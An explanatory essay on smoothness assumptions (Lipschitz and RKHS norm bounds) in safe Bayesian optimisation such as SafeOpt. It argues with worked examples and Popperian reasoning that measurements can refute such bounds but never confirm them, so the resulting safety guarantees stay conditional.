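# Why data can refute a smoothness assumption but never confirm it, and what this means for safety guarantees

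## What is a smoothness bound, and why do safety guarantees need one?

A smoothness bound is an assumed upper limit on how sharply an unknown function can change as its input changes. Such bounds matter most in safe exploration, the branch of machine learning that studies systems that must learn by trial without causing harm in any trial, including the first. A typical example is a robot that tunes its own controller. An engineer can use a smoothness bound to prove that the system will, with high probability, never try a harmful setting, and no such proof is possible without some assumption of this kind.

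The guarantee depends on a bound that the system's own data cannot establish. Measurements can show that an assumed bound is too low, if the function changes faster than the bound allows, but no finite set of measurements can show that it is high enough, because the function may still change sharply somewhere that nobody has measured.

### Trying settings that nobody has tried

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its standard form. One of its examples is a therapy for spinal cord injury in which physicians stimulate the cord through an implanted array of electrodes. The electrodes have many possible settings. Some hurt the patient, and nobody knows beforehand which will help most.

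For a setting x, f(x) measures how well the setting works or how much safety margin it leaves. The function f is unknown, and people can learn its value at x only by trying x, usually with some measurement noise. The task is to find a setting where f is high without ever trying one where f(x) is below a safety threshold h. This is stricter than ordinary constrained optimisation, which, as the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) explains, allows trials that violate the constraint as long as the final answer satisfies it.

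If engineers measure ten settings without any noise and find all ten comfortably safe, an eleventh could still be unsafe. We can draw a smooth curve through the ten points, then bend it so that it drops below h at the eleventh setting and recovers before the next measured point. The bent curve fits the data exactly as well as the original. A thousand measurements would not help, because the dip would only have to be narrower. Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without assumptions about f, and Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, also consider any guarantee impossible without them.

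The process needs two assumptions to start. The first is that there is a seed set, meaning at least one setting already known to be safe, because otherwise even the first trial might be unsafe. The second is that safety doesn't drop sharply within a narrow range between tested settings.

### The Lipschitz bound

The simplest way to rule it out is to limit the slope. A function f satisfies a Lipschitz bound L if, for every pair of settings x and x′,

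|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two settings. If x′ is a setting with a known value, the worst that can happen at x is a straight descent at the steepest permitted rate. So x is safe whenever

f(x′) − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h.

In words, the value minus L times the distance must be at least h. Suppose a robot arm has a safety margin of 5 at speed 10, and the threshold h is 1. If the engineer assumes L = 2, the margin can fall by at most 2 for each unit of speed, so the rule certifies every speed up to 12. The engineer then runs the arm at 12 and measures a margin of 4, which extends the certified range to 13.5. Further trials can extend the range in the same way until the margin falls to the threshold.

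If the margin can change by 4 per unit, its value at speed 12 could have been as low as −3, and the rule would still have certified that speed. Choosing a much larger L guards against this error, but with L = 40 the arm may move only a tenth of a unit from its starting speed. A bound large enough to be beyond doubt tends to stop the system from learning anything, so engineers are under constant pressure to assume a smaller L than they can justify.

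### Kernels, and the norm as a measure of roughness

The Lipschitz rule uses each measurement separately and limits nothing but the slope. Most of the work on safe exploration uses a richer description of smoothness, which draws on all the measurements at once. It starts with a kernel, a function k(x, z) that expresses how strongly the values of f at two settings are tied together. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, also called the squared exponential kernel,

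k(x, z) = exp(−(x − z)² / (2ℓ²)).

It equals 1 when the two settings coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ determines how quickly.

Hold x fixed and let z vary, and the Gaussian kernel traces a bump centred on x. Now add up bumps with different centres x₁, x₂, … and different weights α₁, α₂, …, some of them negative. The functions that can be built in this way, together with the limits of such sums, form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Every function in it has a norm, written ‖f‖. For a finite sum of bumps, the norm follows from

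‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The norm grows with the size of the function and with its roughness, which matters more here. Suppose two settings are so close together that k(x₁, x₂) = 0.9. Among all functions in the space that equal 1 at both settings, the smallest norm is about 1.03. If the function must instead equal 1 at one setting and −1 at the other, the smallest norm rises to about 4.47. The values are the same size in both cases, so the increase comes from the sudden change between neighbouring settings.

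A norm bound B is an assumed upper limit on ‖f‖. It implies a limit on steepness as well. For kernels such as the Gaussian one, as Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, recall,

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2(k(x, x) − k(x, z))).

The square root serves as a distance between the two settings. In the example it is about 0.447, and multiplying it by 4.47 gives 2, the size of the jump from 1 to −1. The converse is false, because a function can have a bounded slope and still lie outside the RKHS. For example, |x| has a slope of at most 1 everywhere, but its kink keeps it out of the Gaussian kernel's RKHS, which contains only infinitely smooth functions.

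### The error bound for noise-free data

Suppose for now that the measurements are exact. Many functions in the RKHS pass through all of them. One of these has the smallest norm, and it is called the minimum-norm interpolant, s. Computing it takes only linear algebra. Let y be the column of measured values, K the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured settings, and k(x) the column of kernel values between x and each measured setting. Then

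s(x) = yᵀK⁻¹k(x) and ‖s‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y.

The interpolant is the best guess at f, and an inequality limits how wrong the guess can be:

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) · √(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²).

Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, trace it back to work by Weinberger and Golomb in 1959. The left-hand side is the error at an untried setting x. P is the power function,

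P(x) = √(k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)),

which is zero at every measured setting and grows in the gaps between them. It depends on where the measurements are and not at all on what values came out. The remaining factor is a kind of unspent budget. The data already force f to have a norm of at least ‖s‖, and whatever ‖f‖² has beyond ‖s‖² is available for surprises elsewhere.

The proof that Maddalena and colleagues give is short enough to sketch. Imagine one more measurement, at x, which returns the true value f(x). The interpolant through the enlarged data has squared norm

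‖s‖² + (f(x) − s(x))² / P(x)².

Since f itself passes through all of these points, its own squared norm cannot be smaller than this. Rearranging gives the inequality.

In practice ‖f‖ is unknown, so the error bound uses B instead. Suppose a single measurement has value 2, an untried setting x has kernel value 0.9 with the measured one, and the safety threshold is 0.5. Then s(x) = 1.8, P(x) is about 0.44 and ‖s‖² = 4. With B = 3, the error is at most 0.97, so f(x) is at least 0.83 and x is certified safe. But if the true norm is 5, the error can reach 2.0 and f(x) can be as low as −0.2. A function with norm 5 exists that passes through the measured point and takes exactly that harmful value at x, so a better estimate from the same data could not rule it out.

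Maddalena and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed and valid B, another exact measurement never widens the interval around s(x) at any setting. More data can narrow it a great deal. But B is the only quantity used to calculate the interval that does not come from the kernel or the data.

### How SafeOpt works

Real measurements are noisy, and the standard method for that case is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced. Tokmak and colleagues call it arguably the most popular algorithm in safe Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of f to choose the next setting to try. Engineers have used SafeOpt and its descendants to tune quadrotors, robot arms and walking robots.

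The statistical model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that the kernel defines. After each measurement it yields a mean μ(x), the current estimate of f(x), and a standard deviation σ(x), which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. These are the noisy counterparts of s and P, and turn into them as the assumed noise shrinks to zero. SafeOpt takes a finite list of candidate settings, the kernel, a Lipschitz bound L, the threshold h and a seed set, and repeats the following round:

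1. For each setting, compute the confidence interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) and keep only the part that also lies inside the intervals from all earlier rounds. The lower end, ℓ(x), is a lower confidence bound: a number computed from data that lies at or below the true value with a stated probability. Call the upper end u(x).
2. Enlarge the safe set. A setting x′ joins it if some x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. This is the Lipschitz rule again, with a cautious estimate in place of the exact value.
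3. Mark the settings in the safe set that could still turn out to be the best, which are those whose u(x) is at least as high as the highest ℓ in the set.
4. Mark the settings that could enlarge the safe set. A setting qualifies if u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the set, so that a good result there might certify something new.
5. Among all the marked settings, try the one with the widest interval, record the result and update μ and σ.

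Everything depends on the multiplier β. If it is too small, the intervals miss the true function and step 2 lets harmful settings in. Sui and colleagues took their formula from earlier work on Gaussian processes. Written for an interval μ ± βσ, and with B as a limit on the norm itself, it reads

β = √(2B² + 300 γ log³(t/δ)).

(The original has 2B where this has 2B², because Sui and colleagues let B stand for a limit on the squared norm.) Here t counts the rounds, δ is the failure probability that the user will accept, and γ, the maximum information gain, measures how much t observations could at most reveal about f. The formula is still in use: *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (2026) applies it to mobile phone networks. Its large constant makes for very wide intervals, however, and Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*,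 name a later result by Chowdhury and Gopalan as the one that analyses of SafeOpt now use most. With B in place of the unknown norm it is

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))),

where R describes the scale of the noise. This version shows plainly where the assumption enters. The second term concerns noise. The first term is simply B, and σ(x) multiplies it at every setting. With R = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, the noise term comes to about 0.56. Whether β is 2.6 or 10.6 then depends almost entirely on whether the engineer believes that B is 2 or 10.

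*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* reports that most practical applications set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. According to the review, this can produce usefully cautious behaviour but often invalidates the theory. Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula can justify β = 2 only for functions whose norm is below 2, so choosing that constant means assuming a norm bound without stating it.

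The Lipschitz bound is easier to dispense with. Sui and colleagues point out that a setting can also count as safe when its own lower confidence bound is at or above h, with no use of L at all, and Fiedler and colleagues report that a variant of this kind has become particularly popular in robotics. There B carries the whole weight of the safety claim. (The opposite choice, to rely on L alone, is also possible.)

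### What the guarantee promises

The theorem of Sui and colleagues has these conditions:

- f satisfies the Lipschitz bound L that the algorithm uses.
- f lies in the RKHS of the chosen kernel, and its norm is at most B.
- The noise has mean zero given everything that happened before, and its size never exceeds a fixed limit.
- The seed set is not empty, and every setting in it really is safe.
- β follows their formula.

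If all of them hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt both tries only settings with a value of at least h and, after a finite number of rounds, recommends a setting within a chosen tolerance ε of the best one that can be reached safely from the seed set. The theorem also bounds the number of rounds. If a stretch of harmful settings separates the seed set from a better region, and the stretch is too wide for the Lipschitz rule to cross, SafeOpt will never reach that region.

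This is a conditional guarantee, a claim of the form "if assumption A holds, the probability of harm is at most δ". Fiedler and colleagues stress that f is fixed and that the probability refers only to how the data arise. So δ = 0.01 means that, if the assumptions hold, unlucky noise leads to a harmful trial in at most one run in a hundred. It does not include the chance that B is too low, and if B is too low, the theorem gives no bound on the probability of harm.

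Some of the conditions are also easier to check than others. The formula for β can be checked by arithmetic, and repeated trials at one safe setting give at least some evidence about the noise. L and B are harder to check because they concern f everywhere, including at settings nobody has tried. Sui and colleagues observe that on a finite list of settings, with a sufficiently rich kernel, f automatically has some finite norm, but this doesn't provide the number the algorithm needs.

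The SafeOpt experiments illustrate the gap. The synthetic tests used 100 random functions drawn from the same Gaussian process that SafeOpt used as its model, and L was estimated from the gradients of functions drawn in the same way, so the assumptions matched the test functions by construction. The spinal therapy tests used recordings from injured rats, with the kernel fitted to 351 stimulations. There, SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable settings, while a standard algorithm without safety rules soon chose a harmful one. These results are encouraging, but Fiedler and colleagues infer from the description that the experiments used a heuristic in place of the proven confidence interval. If so, the results are evidence that the algorithm is cautious in practice, but they do not test the theorem.

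### A known norm bound is still the standard assumption

Ten years of further work have improved almost every part of this construction except B. In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) extend the confidence intervals to many more kinds of noise. Their error bound has one part for the noise and another, proportional to B, for the unexplored gaps in the data. They take B as known and describe it as "commonly assumed in the literature". Tokmak and colleagues also relax the conditions on the noise, but their algorithm also requires the norm of f as an input.

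The assumption is now used to control whole systems as well as to tune a few parameters. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, prove that a controller can start with no data and no backup and still keep a system safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The unknown function is the system's law of motion, and the guarantee requires each of its components to have a norm below a known positive number. That number goes into β, as in SafeOpt.

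Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain most explicitly, in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, why a guarantee needs such a number. They write that safe exploration without prior knowledge is "generally ill-posed", because no way of acting can be certified as safe if the unknown dynamics could be anything. Their assumption is also more modest than most, because the engineer starts from a prior model, perhaps a simulator, and B limits only the difference between that model and reality. The difference is smaller when the simulator is good, but it is still an unknown function, and someone has to state how rough it can be.

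Several researchers who work with these bounds regard the need to know B as the weak point. Lahr and colleagues, who assume a known B themselves, list knowing its correct value among the limitations of their method. Fiedler and colleagues call it the most delicate assumption behind SafeOpt. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write that, to their knowledge, there is currently no way to derive a norm bound from the prior knowledge engineers typically have. In their simulations, an invalid bound led to significant safety violations. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about prior knowledge, so the obvious alternative is to estimate B from the measurements.

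## Why can data refute a bound but not confirm it?

Suppose again that every measurement is exact. Even then, measurements can refute a bound such as L or B but never confirm it. Noise makes refutation harder and calls for statistical tests.

Data refute a bound when no function can both satisfy it and pass through all the measured points. If at least one such function exists, the data don't refute the bound, but it may still be false, because f may be a different function that fits the same data and violates the bound.

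### How measurements refute a bound

The test for a Lipschitz bound divides the difference in value between each pair of measured settings by the distance between them. If the result exceeds L for even one pair, L is too low. In the earlier example, the robot arm had a safety margin of 5 at speed 10, and its engineer assumed L = 2. A reading of 4.4 at speed 10.25 would give a slope of 2.4 and refute that assumption.

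This test finds every contradiction that the data contain. If no pair has a slope above L, then the function

g(x) = the smallest of the values yᵢ + L · d(x, xᵢ)

passes through all the measured points and satisfies L everywhere. So the steepest slope between any two readings is exactly the smallest Lipschitz bound that the data leave unrefuted.

For a norm bound, the test uses the minimum-norm interpolant s. A Hilbert space has an inner product, a generalisation of the dot product of two arrows, and in an RKHS the inner product of a function with the bump k(·, x) equals the function's value at x. Since f and s agree at every measured setting, f − s is zero there, and so its inner product with each bump centred on a measured setting is zero. But s is a weighted sum of those bumps. It follows that f − s is at right angles to s, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

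‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖².

Geometrically, s is the projection of f onto the linear combinations of those bumps, so ‖s‖ is at most ‖f‖. We can compute ‖s‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y from the data. If it exceeds B², then ‖f‖ exceeds B and the data refute the bound. Otherwise, s fits the data and satisfies the bound, so the data do not refute it.

In a small example with two settings, 0 and ln 2 (about 0.69), the kernel is k(x, z) = exp(−|x − z|), the only reading is f(0) = 1, and B = 2. The kernel value between the two settings is 0.5. At x = ln 2, the interpolant is 0.5 and P(x)² is 0.75, while ‖s‖² is 1. If B is valid, the error there is at most √0.75 · √(4 − 1) = 1.5, so f(ln 2) must lie between −1 and 2.

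Now suppose the engineer measures at ln 2 and reads v. The interpolant through both points has squared norm

1 + (v − 0.5)² / 0.75.

A reading of 2.3 gives a norm of about 2.31, which refutes B = 2, while a reading of 1.5 gives about 1.53, which is consistent with it. The norm is exactly 2 at v = −1 and v = 2, so a new reading refutes the bound if and only if it falls outside the interval from −1 to 2.

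A reading of exactly 0.5 would match the prediction and leave the computed norm at 1, half of what B = 2 permits. It would not confirm the bound, because functions with norms of 10, 1,000 or any larger number also take the values 1 at 0 and 0.5 at ln 2.

### Why no finite set of measurements confirms one

The Lipschitz case is the easiest to picture. Suppose the settings run from 0 to 1 and the safety threshold is h = 0. An engineer measures f at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and reads 1 every time. The steepest slope between any two readings is 0, so the data do not refute any Lipschitz bound. If the engineer assumes L = 4, the lowest value f could take is 1 − 4 × 0.125 = 0.5, halfway between neighbouring readings. This is above h, so the Lipschitz rule certifies the whole range as safe.

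But the same five readings could come from a function that equals 1 everywhere except between 0 and 0.25, where it falls with slope 10 to −0.25 at the midpoint and climbs back just as steeply. Every setting between 0.10 and 0.15 would then be harmful. The critical slope is 8, because a dip has to fall by 1 within a distance of 0.125 to reach the threshold. If f is nowhere steeper than 8, the five readings guarantee safety. We cannot tell from the readings whether f meets this condition, because a slope computed from two readings is only the average slope over the gap between them.

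The general proof adds a bump where nobody has measured. Let ρ(g) stand for the roughness of a function g, meaning either its steepest slope or its RKHS norm. Take any function g that fits the data and has finite roughness. Take also a bump p, a function that is zero at every measured setting but has ρ(p) > 0. For any positive number c, the function g + c·p fits the data exactly as well as g does. Both kinds of roughness obey the triangle inequality, which gives

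ρ(g + c·p) ≥ c·ρ(p) − ρ(g).

For any limit M, however large, the roughness of g + c·p exceeds M once c is greater than (M + ρ(g)) / ρ(p). So for every finite set of exact measurements and every M, some function fits the measurements and is rougher than M.

The proof still needs a suitable bump. In the Lipschitz case a triangle that fits inside one of the gaps will do, as in the example. A triangle doesn't work for every kernel, however. The functions in the Gaussian kernel's RKHS are so smooth that any of them that is zero throughout an interval is zero everywhere. Instead, choose an unmeasured setting z, take the kernel's own bump centred there, and subtract the interpolant that matches it at the measured settings:

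p(x) = k(x, z) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(z).

This function is zero at every measured setting but may vary between them. Its value at z is P(z)² and its norm is P(z), where P is the power function from the error bound.

One condition for this argument is that some setting remains unmeasured, which is certain when there are infinitely many settings and only finitely many measurements. If the list of settings is finite, as in SafeOpt, measuring every setting exactly would determine f completely, but the engineer would have to try the harmful settings too.

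The other condition is that the kernel is strictly positive definite, which means that the table K is invertible for any choice of distinct settings. P(z) is then positive at every unmeasured setting. The Gaussian kernel and exp(−|x − z|) meet this condition, but k(x, z) = xz does not. It generates only straight lines through the origin, so one exact reading away from the origin fixes the line and its norm. That reading could confirm B, but only for someone who already knew that f was such a line, which finitely many readings cannot confirm.

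The same bump also changes the value of f. Since p(z) is positive, a large enough c, with a plus or a minus sign, makes the function at z as high or as low as we like. In *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021) conclude that for any proposed limit on f at an unmeasured setting, and any margin, some function in the RKHS fits the data and breaks the limit by that margin. They add that the same holds for Lipschitz functions, so assuming a Lipschitz constant exists, without a number for it, is "vacuous".

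### Why a cleverer procedure does not help

Neither a better statistic nor a better choice of where to measure can get around the proof, because any procedure that uses only the measurements must give the same answer for two functions that produce the same measurements. If the answer after the five readings above is that L = 4 is high enough, it is correct for the constant function but wrong for the one with the dip.

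Data still can't confirm the bound when each setting is chosen based on earlier results. If we run such a procedure on f and then place the bump between the settings it visited, the procedure gets the same first reading on the altered function, so it makes the same second choice, and so on to the end.

Numerical analysts call these altered functions fooling functions and use them to prove how many measurements a task requires. In *The Cost of Deterministic, Adaptive, Automatic Algorithms*, Clancy, Ding and colleagues (2013) built one for quad, a MATLAB routine that computes integrals and selects its sample points automatically. The integral of their spiky function is about 0.3694, but quad returned 0, even with an error tolerance of 10⁻¹⁴, because the function was zero at every point it sampled. Clancy and colleagues accept that every routine of this kind can be fooled, but they object that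 there is no theory of which functions quad handles correctly.

Their own algorithm for approximating functions does assume such a condition, a limit τ on the ratio between a function's largest second derivative and a milder measure of its variation. The algorithm raises τ whenever the samples contradict the current value. In one experiment τ started at 10, and none of the random test functions met the assumption. The check raised τ far enough for 26% of them, but for about 74% the algorithm gave a wrong answer without any warning. When τ started at 1000, a limit that most of the functions did satisfy, silent failures fell to 12%. The check never rejected a valid value of τ, but it missed many invalid ones.

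To confirm L, one would have to find the steepest slope over all pairs of settings, which is a global optimisation problem. Baritompa and Stephens (1996), in *Global optimization requires global information*, prove that a deterministic algorithm without global information about the function must sample a dense set, one that comes arbitrarily close to every point, to find the best value. No finite set of samples is dense in a continuous range. Random sampling does not overcome this limitation, because for some functions its probability of success is arbitrarily small. In the five-sample example, one more reading at a random setting would have a one-in-four chance of landing in the gap that contains the dip, but it would almost certainly miss a dip a thousand times narrower. A Lipschitz bound would provide global information, but assuming one in order to confirm L would be circular.

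### Popper's asymmetry

L is a valid bound if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of settings x and x′. One pair that breaks the inequality therefore refutes the bound. Data cannot confirm the bound, because however many pairs satisfy the inequality, others remain unchecked.

A norm bound has the same form. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* restates the known result that f belongs to the RKHS exactly when the norms of its interpolants, over all finite sets of settings, have a common upper limit, and that the smallest such limit is ‖f‖. So "‖f‖ ≤ B" is true exactly when every finite set of settings yields an interpolant with norm at most B, and a single finite set whose interpolant has a larger norm refutes it.

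The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of science on this kind of claim. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) describes testing as deducing predictions from a theory and comparing them with observation. A failed prediction shows that the theory is false, but after a successful one the theory has passed only "for the time being", because a later test may overturn it. The asymmetry arises, according to Popper, because reports of particular observations can contradict a universal statement but never entail it. Refuting a bound L uses the inference called modus tollens. If L is valid, every pair of readings has a slope of at most L, so a pair with a steeper slope shows that L is not valid. Readings that fit the bound do not support an equally strong inference that L is valid.

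Popper called a theory that had withstood severe tests "corroborated", but denied that this made it true or even probable. Many philosophers and statisticians disagree with him about probability and hold that surviving a test can make a theory more probable. The bump proof holds either way. Assigning a probability to L = 4 after five readings of 1 requires an assumption about how probable narrow dips were before anyone measured, and the readings don't provide that information. A defender of induction can therefore accept the proof and add a probability distribution over functions as an assumption.

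Popper also wrote of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". The same is true of smoothness bounds. A bound of L = 4 rules out more functions than L = 40, so it certifies more settings and is easier to refute.

The weakest claim is that f has some finite Lipschitz constant, with no number given. Finite data cannot refute it, because some function with a finite constant passes through any finite set of points. Claims that something exists are generally hard to refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist", which a failure to find one in a particular place does not disprove. Finite data also cannot refute the claim that f belongs to the RKHS. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* notes that if f lies outside the space, the norms of its interpolants grow without limit, and describes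 this as easy to detect. Rapid growth is a useful warning sign but not a strict refutation, because a function inside the space with a very large norm can produce the same growth over any finite number of measurements. Data can contradict the claim only if the claim includes a specific norm bound B.

Popper qualified the asymmetry too, conceding that no disproof in the empirical sciences is ever conclusive, because a critic can always say that the measurements were unreliable. We assume exact readings here, which rules out that objection, but a critic could still raise it about real instruments.

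Another escape that Popper discusses is to change a definition, which an engineer can do by rescaling the kernel. In the two-point example, the readings 1 and 2.3 refuted B = 2 because the interpolant's norm was 2.31. Multiplying the kernel by 4 halves every norm. The interpolant's norm falls to about 1.15, and the readings no longer refute B = 2. But B = 2 with the new kernel permits exactly the functions that B = 4 permitted with the old one, so the engineer has in effect doubled the bound. Popper proposed to exclude such changes by rules of method, since logic alone allows them. The corresponding rule for an engineer is to fix the kernel and B together before measuring, and to treat a change in either as a new assumption.

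### What more data achieves

More measurements shrink the set of functions that could be f. In the five-sample example, four more readings of 1 at the midpoints would reduce the gaps to 0.125 and raise the critical slope from 8 to 16. A harmful dip could still be there, but it would have to be twice as steep. With n evenly spaced readings the critical slope is 2(n − 1), so 1,001 readings raise it to 2,000. If the engineer knows from elsewhere, perhaps from the physics of the system, that no slope can exceed 100, then 51 readings are enough to guarantee safety, but without such knowledge no number of readings is enough. The number of settings to test also grows steeply with the number of parameters. Testing nine values for each of six parameters takes 531,441 settings.

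Each new exact reading likewise raises the interpolant's norm ‖s‖ or leaves it unchanged. If f belongs to the RKHS and the measurements eventually fill the whole range densely, ‖s‖ converges to ‖f‖, but after finitely many readings it can still be below ‖f‖. The table compares the constant function with the function that has the dip, using the kernel exp(−|x − z|) and evenly spaced settings from 0 to 1.

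| Exact readings | Interpolant norm, constant function | Interpolant norm, function with the dip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.209 | 1.209 |
| 3 | 1.221 | 1.221 |
| 5 | 1.224 | 1.224 |
| 9 | 1.224 | 3.729 |
| True norm | 1.225 | 3.729 |

After five readings the norm seems to have settled. It has if f is the constant function, but if f is the function with the dip, the norm is about a third of its true value. An engineer who took the levelling-off as a sign that B = 2 was generous would compute that f is at least 0.43 at the setting 0.125, where the function with the dip is actually −0.25.

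Scharnhorst and colleagues give an example in which the interpolant's norm levels off at the right value. They built a function from 25 Gaussian bumps and sampled it at 80 random settings. After about 40 samples, the interpolant's norm was almost equal to the function's, and samples at the peaks and valleys alone gave more than 90% of it. This suggests that a moderate amount of data can give a close estimate of the norm when the function has no hidden detail. But they could tell that the estimate was close only because they had built the function and knew its norm. For an unknown f, they recommend multiplying the computed norm by a safety factor chosen by experts, which they say offers "no hard guarantees".

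There also seems to be no formula for the norm that avoids this difficulty. Of the known formulas Fiedler and colleagues reviewed, those that work for any kernel generally build the norm up from finite sets of points, and numerical methods based on them give lower bounds, not upper ones. For many common kernels, the norm also equals an integral over the frequencies in f, with high frequencies weighted most, but computing it requires knowing f everywhere. Fiedler and colleagues also doubt that choosing a "very conservative" B solves the problem, because it is unclear what counts as conservative without any indication of the true norm's size.

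In the equation ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖², the data determine ‖s‖². The term ‖f − s‖² depends on what f does between the measured settings, and after any finite number of measurements it can be zero or arbitrarily large. Methods that extrapolate the rising norms of s estimate this term from how quickly the rise slows down, which requires a further assumption about f.

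## How is a bound tested when measurements are noisy?

Measurement errors can make two readings differ by more than a bound allows even when f satisfies it. Testing a bound on real data therefore requires a second assumption, about the noise. The simplest is that each reading yᵢ lies within a fixed distance η of the true value f(xᵢ).

### Noise with a known limit

*Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems* (Milanese and Novara, 2004) considers the set of all functions that are nowhere steeper than L and pass within η of every reading. The data refute the assumptions exactly when this set is empty.

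Nobody can search through infinitely many functions, but Milanese and Novara show that a short calculation is enough. At a measured setting xᵢ, f can be at most yᵢ + η, and from there it can rise no faster than L. So f never lies above

ceiling(x) = the smallest of the values yᵢ + η + L · d(x, xᵢ).

The test compares the ceiling with yⱼ − η, the lowest value permitted by the reading at each measured setting xⱼ. If the ceiling is below this value at any measured setting, no function meets both assumptions. If it is above this value at every measured setting, some function does. The test is undecided only when the ceiling equals this value at some measured settings and is above it at the rest, because Milanese and Novara require f to have a continuous slope and the ceiling has kinks. If we allow kinks, the ceiling itself meets both assumptions in this case, so the test is exact.

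The test subtracts 2η from the difference between each pair of readings before dividing by the distance between the settings. Suppose two settings are 0.1 apart and the readings are 1.0 and 1.9. A bound of L = 4 lets f change by at most 0.4 over that distance. If no error exceeds 0.1, the true values differ by at least 0.7, which refutes L = 4. If errors may reach 0.25, the true values could be 1.25 and 1.65, so the readings do not refute L = 4.

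| Assumed noise limit η | Smallest L that the two readings leave unrefuted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.45 or more | 0 |

A boundary thus separates the pairs of η and L that the data refute from those they don't. Milanese and Novara's noise limit is a fixed amount plus a percentage of the reading, so their boundary is a surface above the plane of those two numbers. For any given noise limit, every slope bound below the surface is refuted and every one above it is unrefuted.

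They used the surface to model a water heater from 3,000 records of its temperature and voltage. The thermometer was accurate to half a degree, so they set the fixed part of the noise limit to 0.5. They chose a slope bound of 2.7 after finding that the steepest slope of a neural network fitted to the data was 2.5. Then they picked the percentage, 3%, that gave the best predictions among the unrefuted combinations. They remark that the exact choice is not critical, because the prediction error changed little around it. That is reassuring for average predictions, but the width of a guaranteed interval depends directly on the slope bound L, and the value of 2.7 came from a curve fitted to the same measurements.

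Milanese and Novara call assumptions "validated" when at least one function is consistent with both them and the data. They acknowledge that one can only check whether the data invalidate the assumptions, and they cite Popper for the point that future data may still overturn validated ones. "Unrefuted" is the safer word, particularly in a safety argument, where a reader may take "validated" to mean confirmed.

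A norm bound B is tested the same way. Scharnhorst and colleagues compute the highest and lowest values that f can take at a setting if its norm is at most B and it passes within η of every reading. This is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve reliably, and it has no solution exactly when the data refute the combination of B and η. In the earlier two-point example, exact readings of 1 and 2.3 required a norm of at least 2.31, which refuted B = 2. If each reading may be off by 0.3, the true values could be 1 and 2, which a function with norm 2 can fit, so the data no longer refute B = 2.

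### Which assumption failed?

The readings of 1.0 and 1.9 refute the combination of L = 4 and η = 0.1, but they don't show which of the two is wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, who described it in the early twentieth century. An experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction from it always takes further assumptions. When the prediction fails, we can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false.

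For a smoothness bound, the other suspects include:

- **The kernel.** A norm bound means nothing without a kernel. Values of 1 and −1 at two settings need a norm of 4.47 if the kernel value between them is 0.9, but only 2 if a shorter length scale lowers the kernel value to 0.5. What looks like a low B may be a length scale that is too long.
- **The independence of the noise.** Averaging many readings reduces the noise only if their errors are at least partly unrelated. A sensor that has drifted out of adjustment adds the same error to all of them. The bounded-noise tests avoid this assumption, but most tests for random noise need it.
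- **A function that changes over time.** If a motor warms up between two readings, they belong to two different functions, and the difference between them says little about the slope of either.
- **The recorded settings.** The machine may not have run at exactly the setting in the log. Milanese and Novara count such errors as part of the noise, which means that η has to be large enough to cover them.

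Whether the engineer raises the noise bound η or the smoothness bound L affects how far beyond the second setting the system may go. Suppose the threshold h is 0. Raising η to 0.25 and keeping L = 4 puts the value at the second setting at 1.65 or more, which certifies a further 0.41. Keeping η = 0.1 and raising L to 7 puts the value at 1.8 or more, but certifies only a further 0.26. Both changes fit the data, but raising η lets the engineer explore about 60% further, which creates an incentive to blame the noise.

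When new samples leave their optimisation problem without a solution, Scharnhorst and colleagues treat this as a sign that the noise limit η was estimated too low from old data and would need to be raised. That may often be right. But the problem can also have no solution because B is too low, and raising η would then hide the violation that the data had just exposed.

Further measurements can help identify which assumption is wrong. Comparing repeated readings at a single setting doesn't involve L or the kernel, so if two of them differ by more than 2η, either the noise limit η is too low or f changed between them. Taking repeats minutes apart and then days apart helps to distinguish these explanations. Repeats cannot confirm η, however, because the spread so far gives only a lower bound on it, and the next reading may be further off.

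Repeating a measurement also cannot reveal an error that is the same every time, and the model of Scharnhorst and colleagues explicitly allows such errors. A constant error cancels out of every slope, so it does not affect a test of L, but it shifts every reading relative to the safety threshold.

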